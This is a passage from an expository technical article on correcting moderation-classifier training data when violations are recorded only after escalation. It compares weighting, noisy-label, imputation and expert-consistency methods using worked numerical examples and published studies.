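The training target should be the chance that a specialist who looked at the post would find a violation, rather than the chance that somebody would escalate it. The scores also need correcting for unenforced violations, or a 5% threshold will keep many posts from specialists who should see them.

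Computer scientists call the general approach learning to defer. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that existing methods depend on a model's ability to judge its own accuracy, but nobody can measure how accurate a model or a person is on cases that have no true label. The RuleSafe-VL results suggest that language models may not judge their own accuracy well either.

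Specialists' time is the other constraint. If a platform with a million posts a day escalated 1% of them, and each took ten minutes to review, it would need more than 200 specialists working full time. Reserving some of their time for randomly chosen posts would also make sense, to avoid a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing.

### Weighting the recorded violations

If engineers know e(x), perhaps from an audit, they can correct a training set without relabeling it. The method from Bekker and colleagues counts each recorded violation as 1/e violations. The additional violations are already in the data with the label "not violating", so the method also subtracts the same number of harmless posts. In terms of the training penalty,

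penalty for a recorded violation = (1/e) · L₁ + (1 − 1/e) · L₀

penalty for any other post = L₀

Here L₁ is the usual penalty when the correct answer is "violating", and L₀ is the penalty when it is "not violating".

In the earlier table of scams and threats, the records contained 45 coded threats out of 1,000 posts, with an enforcement rate of 0.05. Each recorded threat now counts as 20 violations and −19 harmless posts, which gives 900 violations and 955 − 855 = 100 harmless posts. These totals match the truth. The same calculation gives 500 violations and 500 harmless posts for the scams, whose enforcement rate was 0.4. The threats therefore rank above the scams again. Dividing every score by a single constant could not restore this order.

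The weighted estimates become erratic as e approaches zero. Suppose 1,000 posts of some kind all break the rule and e is 0.001. Each recorded violation then counts as 1,000. There is a 37% chance of no recorded violations, which gives an estimate of 0, and an 18% chance of two, which gives 2,000. The average over many such datasets is correct, but a platform has only one. Bekker and colleagues also derive a limit on how far chance can move the result, but their formula doesn't depend on e, so the limit is too low in a case like this. Engineers could cap the weights at 50, but the expected estimate would then be 50 violations instead of 1,000. When e is zero, there are no recorded violations to weight.

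Mistakes in e also distort the count of violations. If engineers thought the rate for coded threats was 0.10 instead of 0.05, they would count 450 violations instead of 900. If they thought it was 0.025, they would count 1,800, which is more than the total of 1,000 posts. Bekker and colleagues expect underestimating the rate to do more harm than overestimating it.

When nobody knows e(x), their software estimates it together with the classifier. It starts with a rough guess at both and calculates how likely each unrecorded post is to be a violation:

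P(violation | not recorded) = p(1 − e) / (1 − p · e)

If a post has a 0.8 probability of being harmful, and harmful posts have a 0.1 probability of enforcement, the post still has a 0.78 probability of being harmful when there is no enforcement record. The missing record is therefore very weak evidence that the post is harmless. The software uses these updated probabilities to retrain its models of harm and enforcement, and repeats the process until the results stop changing. To separate harm from enforcement, it assumes that enforcement depends on only some of the features.

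The method was tested on eight datasets of text, images and other data, with some of the known true labels hidden. It ranked cases significantly better than treating every unlabeled case as negative. It also beat two methods that assume a constant rate, which sometimes did worse than making no correction. Those methods are designed to predict the right number of positives, so when they label the wrong cases positive, they produce false alarms as well as missed cases.

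These tests were easier than correcting for an escalation-only rule would be. Between 20% and 80% of positives had labels, and the software was given the features that determined the chance of a label. Engineers at a platform would have to guess which features affect escalation, and some of those, such as a partner's knowledge of the writer, may not be in the data.

### Correcting for known error rates

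Some methods treat missing enforcement as ordinary label noise. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true answer. All violations then have the same enforcement rate e, and all harmless posts have the same chance f of being recorded as violations. Under this assumption, the paper shows how to adjust any training penalty so that its average is the same as it would be with correct labels. If f is zero, the adjustment is the same as the weighting above with a constant e.

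The advantage over the simpler correction is that f can be larger than zero. In terms of the recorded share s, the true probability is

p = (s − f) / (e − f)

In an earlier example, e was 0.05, f was 0.01 and a post had a 10% chance of breaking the rule, so s was 0.014. The formula recovers the 10%. However, when enforcement is rare, small errors in its inputs can change the result a lot. If engineers thought f was 0.012, they would get about 5% instead.

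An equivalent approach adjusts the prediction instead of the penalty. The classifier estimates p, the software converts it to p · e + (1 − p) · f, and training compares the result with the recorded label. This avoids negative weights but still needs the same two rates, e and f. Neither version takes much computing time. The main objection is that these rates are not constant for a rule enforced only on escalation.

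Developers can apply the same idea to preference labels. Let ε be the chance that a rater picks the wrong answer. If an answer won a share w of its comparisons, the corrected share is

(w − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

This works if errors are equally likely on every pair and ε is below one half. In the earlier illustration, the rule-abiding answer won only 37% of comparisons because most raters didn't know the rule. If a developer corrected the whole dataset for an overall error rate of 10%, that share would fall to 34%, which would strengthen the wrong preference. With the true error rate for these pairs, 63%, the formula gives the correct share, 100%. But a developer could learn that rate only by asking specialists about such pairs, and could then correct the labels directly.

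### Filling in the missing labels

The method that Chang and Wiens developed for hospital data uses information that many moderation records lack, namely which cases somebody checked. It works in four steps:

1. Train a model on the tested patients to predict illness.
2. Train another model on all patients to predict who gets a test.
3. For each untested patient, replace the recorded "healthy" with the first model's estimate.
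4. Retrain the first model on these estimates and the real test results. Lower the estimate for an untested patient more if doctors usually test similar patients. Then return to step 3 until the results stop changing.

The adjustment in step 4 keeps the predictions consistent with the records. It does not change the estimates for the kinds of patients that doctors never test.

The researchers first tried the method on artificial data. In the main comparison, doctors tested 25% of patients. They were twice as likely to test one group as the other, although the group they tested more was half as likely to be ill. The table shows the chance that each model ranked a random sick patient above a random healthy one, across many versions of the data.

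| Training method | Median | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and Wiens's method | 78.7% | 76.8% |
| Tested patients only | 81.5% | 62.3% |

The new method did much better than the usual practice of counting untested patients as healthy, which gave a median of 65.7%. It was typically slightly worse than using only tested patients, but much more reliable.

They then used the hospital records of 5,301 patients to predict sepsis. About 90% of these patients had had the relevant test, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as true and hid some of them according to simulated testing rules. Their method reached a median of 62.0%, compared with 59.3% for the next best method, and came close to the 63.3% of a model trained on all the true labels. None of the models predicted sepsis very well.

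A platform could try the same method if it recorded which posts specialists had checked. The method requires repeated training, which can be slow. A greater concern is that every method the researchers tried left large differences between groups when few patients were tested, and escalation-only rules involve very few checks. The method also assumes that, among people whose other features are the same, group can affect whether doctors test them but not whether they are ill. That assumption can fail for veiled threats, because the same wording can mean different things in different countries.

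### Trusting consistent decisions

De-Arteaga and colleagues make the stronger assumption that experts are probably right when they nearly always make the same decision about a certain kind of case. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions. If the model predicts less than a 5% chance that experts would investigate a case, they accept the experts' decision as the true label. Engineers can then correct for the remaining gaps by giving more weight to investigated cases that were unlikely to be investigated.

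The researchers tested this on calls to a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The data covered 47,305 children, with more than 800 facts about each report. For investigated calls, the data also showed whether a court or agency had placed the child outside the home within two years. The method did not change overall performance on the real data, probably because there were few reports that workers dismissed with great consistency. It helped considerably on partly artificial data, but the researchers had made every confident dismissal in that data correct.

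De-Arteaga and colleagues say that consistent decisions can also come from shared misconceptions. With escalation-only rules, the consistency can come from the frontline instructions, and the method would then accept those decisions as correct and restore the original mistake. Applying the method to specialists' decisions would be safer, for instance if they had looked at many posts of one kind and never thought any of them worth a full investigation.

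The researchers' check on the assumption could be more useful to a platform than the correction itself. They compared a model of the workers' decisions with a model of the outcomes in investigated cases. If workers would almost certainly dismiss a case but the second model rates it as high-risk, one of the two is wrong. A platform could do the same by training a model on specialists' findings, then having specialists audit the posts that the model rates as high-risk but people almost never escalate.
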